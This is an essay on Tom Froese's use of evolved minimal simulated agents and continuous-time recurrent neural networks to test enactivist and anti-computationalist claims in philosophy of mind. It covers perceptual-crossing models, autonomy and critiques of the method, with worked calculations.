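# Tom Froese on evolved robots and minimal simulated agents as a method in philosophy of mind

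## How simulated agents became a tool for philosophy at Sussex

Tom Froese is a cognitive scientist who uses minimal simulated agents to test philosophical claims about minds. He earned his doctorate at the University of Sussex with Ezequiel Di Paolo, then worked in Tokyo and Mexico, and now heads the Embodied Cognitive Science Unit at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). According to OIST's profile page, *Tom Froese*, the unit combines philosophy of mind and computational modelling with experiments on people.

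A typical agent in this work has a disc or a line segment for a body, one or two sensors, a couple of motors, and two or three artificial neurons connecting the sensors to the motors. Researchers call such a simulation a minimal agent model, meaning one with the simplest agent, body and environment that still produce the behaviour they are studying. They have a computer evolve the behaviour, rather than programming it themselves, by randomly varying the agents and keeping those that score well on a task.

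It is not obvious what a simulated agent could teach us about minds. A simulation contains only what its makers put into it, so running one doesn't amount to observing animals, and philosophers of mind have mostly relied on arguments. Around 2000, Inman Harvey, a roboticist at Sussex, developed one answer, and Di Paolo, Jason Noble and Seth Bullock developed another. Froese's work draws on both.

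### The views in dispute

The main target is computationalism, the view that cognition is the processing of internal representations, as in a computer. On this view an animal takes in data through its senses, builds an inner model of its surroundings, works out a plan and sends commands to its muscles. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, traces the classic statement to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held in 1976 that a system for manipulating symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Froese also counts most neural-network research of the 1980s as computationalist. Its practitioners replaced symbols with patterns of activity across many simple units, but they still treated the head as a device that turns inputs into suitable outputs.

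Its first rival is the dynamical view, on which a cognitive agent is best understood as a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that each change at a rate depending on the present values of all of them. These quantities belong to the brain, the body and the surroundings. In his 2005 paper *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Harvey explains the disagreement with the example of an eclipse. An astronomer computes when the next eclipse will come, but the sun, moon and earth don't compute anything as they move. Similarly, a scientist might write a program that predicts a small creature's next move, but it would not follow that the creature's neurons run such a program.

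Enactivism goes further than the dynamical view. It holds that mind arises in the activity of a self-maintaining living body dealing with its world, and that lived experience belongs in the study of mind. Its founding text is *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. A pendulum is a dynamical system, but it does nothing to keep itself in existence, so an enactivist would not credit it with even the beginnings of a mind. Evidence for the dynamical view is therefore not automatically evidence for enactivism, and Froese's case for the method has to close that gap.

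### Breeding an agent

The procedure is called evolutionary robotics, even when the robots exist only in simulation. Harvey names Sussex, Randall Beer's group at Case Western Reserve University, and Dario Floreano's group in Lausanne as early centres.

The modeller begins by choosing a task, a body and some sensors. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, describe a model of perceptual crossing, in which two agents perceive each other through the same contact. The agents face each other on an endless line. Each is 40 units wide and has a single on/off sensor, which switches on when the two centres are less than 20 units apart. The sensor does not detect the other agent's direction or speed. The pair scores well if they are in contact far from where they started, so they must find each other, settle on a direction and travel together.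 Because they face opposite ways, a fixed rule such as "always move left" drives them apart.

Next the modeller writes the agent's controller as a list of numbers, the artificial counterpart of a genome. The controller here is a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), a small network of artificial neurons whose activities change continuously and feed back on one another. A network of three fully connected neurons has nine connection strengths, three biases and three time constants, plus a few gains for the sensor and motors. In *Shrunken Social Brains?*, a 2021 study from Froese's group in Okinawa, Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues used 20 numbers for agents with two neurons and 30 for agents with three. They stored each number as a value between −1 and 1 and scaled it to its proper range when the simulation ran.

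Breeding starts from random lists, and most of the agents built from them are useless. The details vary a good deal between studies. Froese and Di Paolo kept a population of 40 lists. Their program repeatedly picked two at random, ran both, and replaced the worse one with a slightly mutated copy of the better. It stopped after 5,000 generations of 40 contests each, or 200,000 contests in total. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues instead ranked 96 candidates, kept the top 4 per cent, and filled the other places with mutated and recombined copies of those, for 2,000 generations. In Harvey's account, no individual robot gets feedback on how well it is scoring, so any improvement has to come through inheritance.

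### What the network does

The equation for a CTRNN is short:

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\, z_j + S I_i, \qquad z_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(y_j+b_j)}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $dy_i/dt$ is how fast it is changing. The leak term $-y_i$ makes the activation decay towards zero when the neuron receives no input. Each neuron $j$ has an output $z_j$, which the second formula keeps between 0 and 1, and the bias $b_j$ sets how easily that output rises. The weight $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. $I_i$ is the sensor's signal, 1 or 0 in the model above, and $S$ multiplies it. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how quickly the neuron responds. Froese and Di Paolo let evolution set $\tau$ from 1 to 100, $b$ from −3 to 3, $w$ from −8 to 8 and $S$ from 1 to 100.

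An invented example has one neuron, connected only to itself, with $\tau = 1$, $w = 8$, $b = -3$ and $S = 5$. It starts at $y = 0$ with the sensor off. Its output is $1/(1+e^{3})$, about 0.047, so it feeds 8 × 0.047 = 0.38 back to itself and its activation rises. The activation settles near 0.79, where the leak and the feedback cancel out and the output is 0.10.

Now let something touch the sensor. The computer advances the equation in small jumps, here of 0.1 time units. At the resting point the only thing left over is the input of 5, so the first jump adds 0.5 and takes the activation to 1.29. A second jump takes it to 1.79. Then the touch ends. One might expect the activation to fall back to 0.79, and below about 1.66 it would. Above that value the feedback outweighs the leak, and the activation keeps rising by itself until it settles near 7.94, with an output of 0.99. A touch lasting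 0.2 time units has changed the neuron for good. (With $\tau = 100$ the first jump would have added 0.005, and so brief a touch would have left no lasting trace.)

A computationalist could fairly call that a stored bit representing the touch. Harvey would object, because on his account a symbol is something that one party uses to refer to an object for another party, and a network contains no such parties until an observer divides it into a sender and a receiver. Observers can divide it in many ways, often with little reason to prefer one over another. The equation is the same on either reading, and some of the disagreement over what evolved agents prove comes from using different notions of representation.

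Modellers like this type of network partly because it is flexible. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the standard result that a sufficiently large CTRNN can approximate the behaviour of any smooth dynamical system over a finite time, to any desired accuracy. Choosing a CTRNN as the controller therefore excludes little in principle. In practice, the guarantee depends on the network's size and can't be expected to cover one with three neurons.

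The last stage is to find out how the winning agent works. In Froese and Di Paolo's pair, one of the three neurons stays fully on while the agents move together, so the analysis needs only the two that drive the motors. With the sensor off, these two neurons have a single resting point, at activations of −3.4 and −7.5. As the network moves towards that point, the agent's rightward movement slows, which brings the other agent back into contact. Contact switches the sensor on, the resting point jumps to 0.3 and 1.9, and the agent speeds up again. Contact always changes before the network reaches either point, so the steady joint movement is an oscillation between the two.

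### Philosophy of mind with a screwdriver

Harvey calls this kind of work "philosophy of mind with a screwdriver", a phrase he had used in a chapter title by 2000. His old Sussex web page lists his "pet hates", including the careless use of "internal representation" and, particularly, "computation".

The slogan rests on an existence proof, a working model showing that a behaviour can occur without an ingredient said to be necessary for it. Suppose a philosopher holds that foresight is impossible without an inner model of the world. If Harvey builds an agent from known parts, none of which is an inner model, and the agent shows foresight, the claim is false. One case is enough, just as one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. Harvey says that humans and animals may produce the same behaviour by quite different means, so the agent doesn't settle whether rats, for example,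 have inner models.

Harvey's smallest example is one of Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles. A toy cart has its left light sensor wired to the right wheel's motor and its right sensor wired to the left wheel's motor, so that more light on a sensor makes the opposite wheel turn faster. The cart turns towards a lamp and follows it if it moves. Anyone watching would say that the cart is seeking the light. Harvey insists on keeping words like "wanting" and "seeking" out of the description of the wiring, because using mental terms there would assume what the description is meant to explain. He objects even to labelling an infra-red sensor's output "distance-to-wall", since the voltage also depends on the ambient light and on what the wall is made of.

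Harvey's more ambitious examples are evolved agents. Some relearn which landmark marks their goal when the landmark changes without warning. He also cites teams of identical robots that divide roles among themselves, and a robot of Di Paolo's that recovers after the experimenter inverts its visual field, much as people adjust to inverting goggles over some weeks. He reports that analysis of the networks controlling such agents typically finds no perception module, no planning module and no obvious stand-ins for outside objects.

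Evolving these agents builds in fewer of the researcher's assumptions than designing them by hand. An engineer who designs a controller has to split the job into parts, and the natural way to do so is the computationalist division into sensing, modelling, planning and acting. If the finished robot contains a planner, it may be only because the engineer put one there. Artificial evolution starts from random lists, with no planner specified in advance. Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, claim only that the method has "minimal (or controllable) prejudices". The qualification "controllable" is fair, because many assumptions remain.

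The designer contributes more than the two things Harvey lists, which are the rule that turns a list of numbers into a nervous system and the rule that scores behaviour. Someone also picked the task, the body, the sensors and the type of neuron, and in a model this small those choices account for much of the result. The scoring rule can also reward the wrong behaviour. Harvey gives the example of a robot that is meant to cross a crowded floor without bumping into anything and is scored by distance travelled. Evolution typically produces a robot that spins rapidly in a tight circle, covering a great distance and hitting nothing. The experimenter then has to rewrite the rule to favour fairly straight movement, and each such repair puts a little more of the experimenter's idea of the right behaviour into the model.

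Harvey's existence proofs have a weakness. To refute "no foresight without inner models", one must know that the agent really shows foresight and that it really lacks an inner model. The spinning robot shows that a high score can come from the wrong behaviour, so a score alone doesn't establish foresight. Confirming that there is no inner model requires understanding the evolved network, which Harvey admits is more often than not complex and opaque, and perhaps impossible to analyse.

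### Opaque thought experiments

*Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) starts from that opacity. In an armchair thought experiment, the thinker lays down some premises and sees what follows. A simulation's premises are its program and settings, and the outcome follows from them just as strictly, but nobody can see in advance that it does. The modeller has to run the program, and then has a result without yet knowing why it came out that way.

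For Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, a simulation tests a theory and supplies no data about nature. If a theorist says that certain conditions are enough to produce coordination, a modeller can build those conditions into a simulation and see whether coordination appears. If it does, the theory is at least coherent on that point. If it does not, the result is harder to interpret, because the theory may have left something out or the evolutionary search may have missed a solution that exists. Some researchers in artificial life, the field that studies living processes by building artificial ones, had hoped that simulations would supply data about nature. Silverman and Bullock (2004), in *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, describe the hope that artificial creatures would add to the stock of observed life and so help to separate what is fundamental to living things from the accidents of evolution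 on Earth.

When simulated agents coordinate successfully, somebody still has to work out why. Until then, nobody can tell whether the theorist's conditions were responsible or some quirk of the body or the scoring rule. This demand is stricter than Harvey's slogan suggests, though it hardly comes from a rival camp, since Di Paolo also co-wrote the 2005 paper with Harvey. The need for an explanation is a good reason to keep models tiny. Beisbart (2021), who lists the 2000 paper among the early notices of opacity in simulations, reports the philosopher Paul Humphreys's view that a simulation is opaque roughly because nobody can know all its computational steps. With two or three neurons, a patient analyst can come close to knowing them, as Froese and Di Paolo did with their two resting points.

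Philosophers outside robotics have since become more receptive to simulation as a philosophical method. In *The computational philosophy*, Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021) argue that simulation belongs among philosophy's core methods for many of the same reasons that thought experiments do, and that it is better than thought experiments for some purposes.

In a footnote to his 2007 paper, Froese grants that there are compelling arguments against calling AI results "empirical" in the way that results from the natural sciences are, and that this probably weakens their influence outside the field. He still treats AI as a source of tools for "probing the internal consistency of a theoretical position", a phrase he borrows from Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock. In 2021, Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues, with Froese as senior author, still called their model a simulated "thought experiment".

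## Froese's case that the method serves enactivism, and its limits

Froese recognised early that evolved agents alone would not close the gap between the dynamical view and enactivism. In 2007 he credited AI research with much of the move away from computationalism, but argued that enactivism's success would depend less on AI than on the disciplined study of experience.

### Two stalemates

Froese starts from a philosophical dispute that he thinks neither side can win by argument. He traces to Descartes the computationalist's premises, which hold that any complex thing reduces to basic elements, so a mind could assemble its grasp of a situation from basic representations. The opposing premises come from Martin Heidegger, who held that people first encounter the world as a meaningful whole and that thinking depends on practical skill.

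Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, turned Heidegger's view into an argument against programs that reason from stored facts. Suppose a program stores the fact that a certain hammer is heavy. The hammer's weight matters for driving in a nail but not for counting the tools in a box, so the programmer adds a rule about when weight is relevant. That rule is another stored item, so the program now needs a way to determine when the rule applies. Dreyfus concluded that facts and rules could never produce significance.

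That follows if nobody can build significance out of meaningless parts. Computationalists disagree and are free to reject the premise, but they cannot prove by argument alone that the right arrangement of symbols would mean anything to the system containing them, so the debate reaches its first stalemate.

Building agents seemed to offer a way to test rival views of the mind. Newell and Simon had held that only sustained research could show whether their hypothesis about symbols was viable, and Tim van Gelder held the same about the rival hypothesis that cognitive agents are dynamical systems. Symbol-based programs then ran into serious trouble outside simplified "toy worlds". Robots that relied on constant contact with their surroundings did better, and the philosopher Michael Wheeler took their growing success as experimental support for Heidegger. Harvey's existence proofs belong to this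 stage of the argument.

However, the losing side need not agree that it has lost. In 1988 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus declared that the rationalist tradition had failed its empirical test, but mainstream cognitive science carried on. Wheeler observed that researchers can always treat a failure as a temporary difficulty, and his remedy was to wait for more evidence. Froese doubts that this can work between whole frameworks, because people use a framework to decide what counts as evidence. The result is a second stalemate, for much the same reason as the first. His example is the fossil record, in which short bursts of rapid change interrupt long periods of little change. People who believe that evolution is gradual treat this pattern as noise, while those who believe that it proceeds in bursts treat it as support.

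He says only that experiments can't settle the choice, not that they are useless. He suggests that phenomenology, the careful description of experience as people live it, might help. Francisco Varela and Jonathan Shear had proposed that trained observers' accounts of their own experience and third-person science should constrain each other, with neither having the final word. Froese thinks such training changes how people experience things, and so may change what they can understand. For example, the philosopher Hans Jonas claimed that every organism is concerned with its own continued existence, but argument can't reveal this concern to readers who don't find it in themselves.

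Froese calls this answer tentative. He grants that practising phenomenology does not commit anyone to enactivism, and that its findings need interpreting like any others. The second concession is serious because a computationalist could complete the training, notice everything an enactivist notices, and attribute it all to the brain's representation of its own body. Even if the training did convert people to enactivism, that would not show that enactivism is true.

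### Varying life by computer

Froese later proposed a more direct link between simulation and phenomenology. In *Phenomenology and artificial life*, Froese and Gallagher (2010) liken artificial life to Edmund Husserl's method of free imaginative variation. For example, we can imagine a musical note as higher, louder or coming from another instrument, and it is still a note. If we take away its duration, nothing is left, so duration is essential to it.

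The same exercise is much harder with a living thing, because nobody can picture what a body would do if one of its many interacting processes worked differently. A simulation can calculate this, even for creatures that never existed, which is why people in the field speak of studying "life as it could be". Froese and Gallagher suggest using a computer to handle some of the complexity that people can't imagine.

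The comparison is attractive but incomplete. When I remove the duration from an imagined note, I can see why the note disappears too. A simulation gives no such insight, as Froese and Gallagher accept, because it is opaque in the sense Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock described. The computer here also varies the organisation of living bodies. That may help with the biological half of enactivism, but the study of lived experience, on which Froese placed his hopes in 2007, still has to be done by people.

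### The agents run on computers

An obvious computationalist objection is that the supposed evidence against minds being computers comes from a computer. In the 2008 model of two facing agents, the agents are nothing more than a program updating a list of numbers 500 times per trial.

The usual answer is Harvey's point about eclipses, that computing a process doesn't make the process a computation. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, answer in this spirit. They treat simulations as tools for understanding mind and life and have no interest in claiming that the simulated agents have minds. (Enactivists disagree among themselves, they note, about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could also be one.)

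I think this answer is right, but it limits what the model can show. If the simulated agent has no mind, it is an example only of behaviour without representations, not of a mind without them, and computationalists never denied that such behaviour exists. The model can still serve as one of Harvey's existence proofs, but that removes only one of the arguments for representations.

The retort gets stronger when we look inside the networks. Froese and Ziemke describe an agent, evolved by Eduardo Izquierdo and Harvey, that has to find food at one end of a temperature gradient. The food is at the warm end in some environments and at the cold end in others. The agent learns which, and relearns if the arrangement changes, although its connection strengths never alter. Analysis showed that its slowest neuron appeared to "keep track of" the type of environment. That description closely fits what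 a computationalist means by a representation, but an enactivist can attribute the representation to the observer, as Harvey would with the neuron that retained a touch, so Froese's second stalemate recurs here on a very small scale.

In an appendix, Froese and Ziemke say that enactivism need not replace computationalism but should mark out where that view applies, with symbolic computation as one specialised form of cognition among others. They say it is up to enactivists to show how objective thought could arise from the activity of organisms. Froese (2011), in *Breathing new life into cognitive science*, is similarly careful about the idea that life and mind are continuous. He calls it an unusual starting point and says he must first establish that it can be one at all.

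### Circles and diamonds

Another criticism comes from two people who like this kind of research, the philosopher Manuel de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble, co-author of the paper on opaque thought experiments. *Beyond persons* (de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble 2008) argues that modellers rely on a vocabulary they claim to do without. Its example is an agent evolved by Randall Beer, which slides left and right beneath falling shapes and detects them with seven range sensors. Beer selected agents for catching circles and avoiding diamonds, and the best one succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time. He analysed the agent and its surroundings mathematically without needing to posit a circle detector or a diamond detector.

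De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble are happy to give up the detectors, but they object to what they take to be Beer's next step, giving up all talk of the agent's knowing or perceiving anything and keeping only the mechanism. Someone given only the differential equations would find it extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to discover that the mechanism serves to catch circles. Nor would they know which features of the surroundings to put into the equations in the first place. The mechanism explains how the agent catches circles, but we need the description "catches circles" to know what we are explaining.

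The argument works against people who think the equations are enough, and Froese isn't clearly one of them. Like his critics, he treats cognition as spanning an agent and its surroundings, but he disagrees with them about what an agent is. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble hold that an adaptive evolutionary history is enough reason to treat something as an agent. Froese thinks it isn't, because the purpose the thing serves might still be someone else's. To adapt an example from his critics, we can't explain a can-opener without mentioning cans, but the purpose of opening them belongs to the people who use it.

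### Two kinds of autonomy

Froese and Di Paolo distinguish two senses of autonomy. Evolved agents have behavioural autonomy, which means they act without step-by-step control by the experimenter. Froese holds that they lack constitutive autonomy, which means producing and maintaining one's own identity under conditions where it could be lost, as a living cell does.

Froese and Ziemke use a comparison from Jonas to argue that meaning comes from an organism's precarious existence. A target-seeking torpedo senses and steers, and we can say that it has a goal, but it exists whether or not it is running. An organism has to keep going to exist at all, so events can be good or bad for it. Froese and Ziemke admit that this doesn't strictly prove their claim, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it yields.

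An evolved agent fails the test from the start, because the experimenter has to define what counts as an individual before the program can score, copy and mutate any. Giving the agent something to maintain helps only partly. In Di Paolo's robot, which recovers from an inverted visual field, each artificial neuron has a range of acceptable activity. Swapping the left and right light sensors makes the robot avoid the lights it used to approach. This drives neurons out of their range, and their incoming connections then change until the activity returns to normal. In some robots that also restores the light-seeking. But normal neural activity and light-seeking go together only because evolution happened to link them, under a score that rewarded both. A network could bring its neurons back into range while the robot went on avoiding lights, and this would do the robot no harm.

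For Froese and Ziemke, the "hard problem of enactive AI" is getting a system to produce its own identity. They say that neither evolutionary robotics nor design by hand appears able to solve it. Simulated chemistry had got further by then. Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki had modelled a cell that keeps repairing its own membrane and, as a side effect, drifts towards richer supplies of the material it needs. But nobody had yet produced an artificial system that both made itself and regulated its interactions with its surroundings.

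Alvaro Moreno and his colleagues in San Sebastián argued that evolutionary robotics could not produce agency like that of living things, because such agency requires metabolism. A cell manages a flow of matter and energy and uses it to rebuild itself. Its molecules are active from the start, so new combinations of them can do new things. The building blocks of a simulated agent are inert. An artificial neuron follows its equation and never wears out or needs replacing, so the agent's organisation has to come from a designer. Moreno's group favoured synthesising real chemical systems instead.

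Froese and Di Paolo concede that evolutionary robotics is not the way to create a living thing. They reply that a model can clarify what metabolism requires without itself metabolising, and that constitutive autonomy may exist outside chemistry. For the second point they can draw on Moreno himself, who with Xabier Barandiaran had argued that metabolism builds and maintains the nervous system but interferes little with its moment-to-moment activity, so the nervous system can have an organisation of its own. Perhaps a pattern of neural activity could sustain itself, somewhat as a cell does chemically.

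This still leaves the experimenter deciding what the individual is. To avoid this, Froese and Di Paolo call the evolved thing a "component" instead of an agent, and treat artificial evolution as a search for components whose dynamics might give rise to a self-maintaining system. The experimenter defines the components but has to find out case by case whether they form any larger unity.

Relabelling changes where one looks for autonomy but leaves the program as it was. It also has a weakness, because the experimenter still writes the scoring rule. If that rule rewards what the components do together, the experimenter has already helped shape the larger unity.

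### Two components and a recording

Their test case is the travelling pair described earlier. Froese and Di Paolo had built it in *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction* (2008) with a psychological experiment by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen in mind. In that experiment, two-month-old infants interacted with their mothers over live video. When the researchers switched to a recording of the mother, the infants became distressed or withdrew.

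Froese and Di Paolo tried the same thing on the simulated pair. They first ran 150 live trials, scoring each by the distance from the origin at which the two last crossed, divided by ten. The mean score was 268, or about 2,680 units. They then recorded one component's movements in the best trial and played them back to the other, which started from the same position and internal state as before. Over 150 of these playback trials, the mean score was 19.

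The failure is surprising because the pair copes well with disturbance. During evolution each sensor gave the wrong reading 5 per cent of the time, and performance fell to zero only when errors approached 50 per cent, where the sensor carries no information. The recorded partner's movements are not at fault either, since they come from the most successful trial.

Froese and Di Paolo traced the breakdown step by step. In a live trial, the partner responds to each contact by moving away slightly, which restores the gap between the two. A recording can't respond, so each contact leaves the gap a little smaller, which makes further contact more likely. Each contact also excites the live component's motor neurons. By about the third time unit, the neuron for rightward movement is at its maximum, while the one for leftward movement keeps rising. Around the sixth, the live component falls behind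 and moves off in the opposite direction. With no more contact, its network settles near the resting point that it never reaches in live interaction.

The replay fails because of noise. Without noise, the live component would sense the same contacts at the same moments and respond in the same way, so the replay would reproduce the original trial exactly. With noise, the component's sensors and motors go slightly wrong at different times than in the original trial, and the recording can't adjust. The test therefore shows that the joint movement needs a responsive partner to remain stable under disturbance, but not that a component can never produce the movement without one.

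Froese and Di Paolo then asked whether the pair as a whole has constitutive autonomy, using a two-part definition of Varela's. First, the system must be a network of processes that depend on each other for their continued production. The pair seems to meet this condition if we count each component's oscillation as a process. The networks themselves exist regardless, but each oscillation keeps going because of the other. Second, the processes must make up a unity that one can recognise in the domain where they exist. Froese and Di Paolo conclude that the pair doesn't meet this one. The line contains nothing else, so the pair has nothing to interact with or distinguish itself from, and it isn't clear that travelling along the line helps keep the pair together as a system.

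They proposed adding other objects for the pair to deal with, and making its survival as a pair depend on its behaviour. The Artificial Life XI conference rejected the paper, and they issued it as a Sussex research report. The paper is fair-minded, but its attempt fails because the model doesn't contain an autonomous system. Looking for one still forced them to ask what "process" and "unity" mean outside chemistry, which Varela's definition doesn't specify.

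### Irruption theory

Since 2023 Froese has been developing irruption theory, which starts from an objection to enactivism. Enactivists explain an animal's behaviour by the organisation of the whole organism, and they tend to identify its motives with that organisation. Froese objects that the motives, as motives, then make no difference to what happens. On his theory, the subjective mind is not reducible to physiology, and motives do make a difference, though it appears indirectly. When an agent acts from a motive, he claims, the material state of its body does not fully determine what happens next, and its physiology becomes harder to predict. He proposes to measure this unpredictability as entropy in neural activity.

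Froese's 2023 paper appeals to artificial life models in which bursts of arbitrary change help a system to organise itself adaptively. The models support the claim that irruptions could be useful to an organism, rather than only disrupting its behaviour. They can't show that motives produce irruptions, because the arbitrary changes in a simulation come from the programmer's random-number generator. Froese bases the link with motives on evidence from living brains that associates action and consciousness with higher neural entropy.

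Froese uses the models in that argument much as he and Di Paolo used their model of a coordinating pair in 2008. They called that model "purely conceptual", meaning that it shows how a possible explanation would work, and others may later test that explanation on real infants and mothers.

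## Does social behaviour belong to individuals or to their interaction?

The infants in Murray and Trevarthen's experiment reacted differently to a live mother and to a recording of her. György Gergely and John Watson proposed that infants have an innate module for detecting whether someone is responding to them. Their proposal fits methodological individualism, the assumption that mechanisms inside each individual can fully explain social behaviour.

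Enactivists doubt that the infant needs such a detector. A replay may fail simply because it lacks the mutual adjustment that kept the simulated pair of 2008 together. In 2010 Hanne De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Shaun Gallagher made the bolder claim that social interaction can be part of social cognition itself, not only its setting or cause. Someone could agree that the interaction keeps two people together and still deny that it is part of anyone's mind. Much of the dispute is about whether the evidence for the weaker claim also supports the stronger one.

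### Two people on a ring

In *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) had two blindfolded participants each move a cursor left and right along a line of 600 units, whose ends joined to form a ring. Whenever a cursor overlapped something, its owner felt an all-or-nothing touch on one finger. Each participant could run into three things, all four units wide: the partner's cursor, a static object, and a "shadow" that copied the partner's movements from 48 units away. The task was to click on meeting the partner. Each pair had three five-minute sessions, according to *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*, a later study in the same line of research.

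The partner and the shadow move in exactly the same way. The difference is that both people feel it when their cursors meet, but a person feels nothing when the other touches their shadow.

About 70 per cent of the clicks were correct, yet a touch from the partner was no more likely to prompt a click than a touch from the shadow. Participants clicked on their partners more often because they ran into them more often. Suppose Ann finds Ben's shadow. Ben has felt nothing, so he goes on searching and the shadow moves away with him. If Ann finds Ben himself, Ben has also found Ann, and both turn back for another touch. The pair therefore found each other without either person being able to tell partner from shadow.

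The participants' clicks gave no sign that individuals could detect responsiveness, so that ability doesn't explain this result. But participants rarely mistook the static object for their partner, and the ability to tell those two apart could still belong to the individual.

### Three neurons instead of eleven

Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007), in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, evolved simulated agents for a version of the task. They scored each pair by how close together the two agents stayed, averaging 1 − d/300 over each trial, where d is the distance between the agents and 300 is the greatest distance possible on the ring. At first the agents stopped on whatever they touched. After the modellers added a delay between a touch and its arrival in the network, the evolved agents scanned back and forth as people do.

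These agents quickly learned to avoid the shadow but had trouble with the static object. Two agents scanning each other in opposite directions keep meeting at the same spot, so each receives much the same pattern of touches as it would from something that never moved. Di Paolo and colleagues went back to the human data and found that about 33 per cent of touches came from the static object, against 15 per cent from the shadow. The model had pointed to a difficulty that people also seem to have, although its makers doubted that people use the agents' strategy.

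Froese and Di Paolo rebuilt the model in 2010. The earlier agents had up to eleven neurons. They found that four were enough, then removed connections by hand until they had a working network of three. They tried hard to remove the delay between a touch and the network registering it, but failed and settled on 25 time units. With a delay below 20 units, the agents could no longer tell each other from the static object. At its cruising speed of about 0.87 distance units per time unit, an agent travels about 22 units before its network registers a touch, so it overshoots and has to come back.

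They tested the pair across the full range of starting positions. The mean score was 0.87 and the worst was 0.60, whereas agents that circle the ring endlessly score 0.5. The three-neuron agents were slightly less reliable than the four-neuron ones and occasionally separated without an external cause.

Next they swapped the inputs, so that each agent's network received the signals from the other agent's touch sensor. An agent could no longer rely on its own movements to account for its input. The mean score was again 0.87, although the worst trial fell to 0.40. Froese and Di Paolo concluded that the interaction compensated for this loss in the individual agents.

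That conclusion attributes too much to the interaction. When the two agents touch each other, both sensors switch on together, so swapping them changes nothing in the one situation the agents have to recognise. The swap does change encounters with static objects, sometimes for the better. An agent that receives its partner's touch turns back, finds nothing there and moves on, whereas before it might have lingered over an object of its own. The swap therefore removes some information but also removes a way for agents to get stuck on static objects, and the unchanged average doesn't show how much either effect contributed.

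### A circuit that did not exist

Froese and Di Paolo then asked how an agent tells its partner from a static object. In a typical trial it touched something three times before either leaving or staying for more. The third touch lasted 116 simulation steps with the static object but only 56 with the partner, which was moving the other way. (A step is a tenth of a time unit.)

To test whether the duration of a touch mattered, the researchers changed the size of the static objects or the agents mid-trial. Shrinking the static objects from four units to three just before the third touch shortened that touch to 101 steps. Both agents then stayed at their static objects until the end of the trial and scored 0.06. Enlarging the agents from four units to ten lengthened their third touch to 108 steps, and the agents drifted apart.

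Each network seemed to contain a simple circuit that added up the time in contact and compared the total with a threshold of about 105 steps. The agent would leave after a longer touch and turn back after a shorter one. Froese and Di Paolo drew a diagram of such a circuit and tried to work out its settings from an unsuccessful trial, in which the agents met, touched four times and separated. Their last touch lasted 64 steps, far below the supposed threshold, so the circuit should have kept them together.

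In the agent's network, one neuron drives the agent left and another drives it right, and without any touch the rightward one dominates. A touch switches the leftward neuron fully on at once, while the rightward neuron's activity falls slowly. If the rightward neuron is still strong when the touch ends, the leftward one stays on for a while and the agent goes back for another contact. If the rightward neuron has fallen below about half of its maximum, the leftward one switches off almost immediately and the agent resumes its search. The rightward neuron also recovers slowly, so the effect of each touch depends on the touches before it. For example, a touch of 64 steps can end one encounter while a touch of 101 steps prolongs another.

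This is a useful warning for psychologists, who often have to infer what is inside a head from behaviour alone. A sensible inference from careful tests was wrong even for an agent with only three neurons.

It is a weaker challenge to methodological individualism. Froese and Di Paolo argue that the agents' sensitivity to each other arises only during interaction, but they also say that the network's slow recovery acts as a kind of short-term memory. This memory is inside the agent, so an individualist could replace the fixed threshold with a running total that fades over time and keep the rest of the explanation. But the individualist still can't explain from inside one agent why the partner's touch is short, because that depends on how both agents are moving.

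### Rewarding agents for finding the shadow

People sometimes get stuck in an argument that everyone involved wants to end. In their third experiment, Froese and Di Paolo looked for a similar case in the simulation, where an interaction continues even though it conflicts with the individuals' aims. This time they scored each agent by how close it was to the other's shadow. Both shadows are displaced in the same direction, so the two agents can't both reach their targets at once.

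Evolution from random starting points failed even after thousands of generations, so Froese and Di Paolo seeded the population with the winner of their first experiment and ran it for almost 5,000 more generations. The best agent, tested against a copy of itself, had a mean score of 0.80, with or without swapped inputs. The agents kept returning to each other. In one trial, an agent followed its partner's shadow for some time. The partner, which had touched nothing for a while, then sped up, and the two met again. Froese and Di Paolo interpreted this as an interaction sustaining itself even though evolution had specifically shaped the individuals to break it off.

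The scoring rule casts doubt on that reading. The following calculation is not in their paper. They give a score of 0 for agents 300 units apart and 1 for agents in the same place, which fits the formula that Di Paolo and colleagues had used. With the shadow as the target, an agent sitting exactly on its partner is 48 units away from that target, and it scores

$$1 - \frac{48}{300} = 0.84.$$

So an agent that finds its partner and ignores the shadow can score 0.84, slightly more than the evolved agents' average, which includes the time they spent searching. The pair's average cannot be higher than 0.84 either. If Ann's agent sits on the shadow of Ben's, it scores 1, but Ben's agent is then 96 units from its own target and scores 0.68, so the average is still 0.84. Anywhere between Ben's agent and its shadow, Ann's agent gains exactly as much as Ben's loses.

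Evolution had therefore not pushed the agents strongly away from each other. An agent that found its partner still got most of the available score, and only the last 0.16 depended on preferring the shadow. That difference created some pressure to prefer the shadow, because the program made agents compete and a small advantage could decide a contest. But the population was descended from agents that sought their partners. The experiment shows that mutual contact persisted despite a mild incentive to leave it, which is a much weaker result than an interaction overriding its participants' goals. Placing the shadow 150 units away would be a harder test, because staying with the partner would then score only 0.5.

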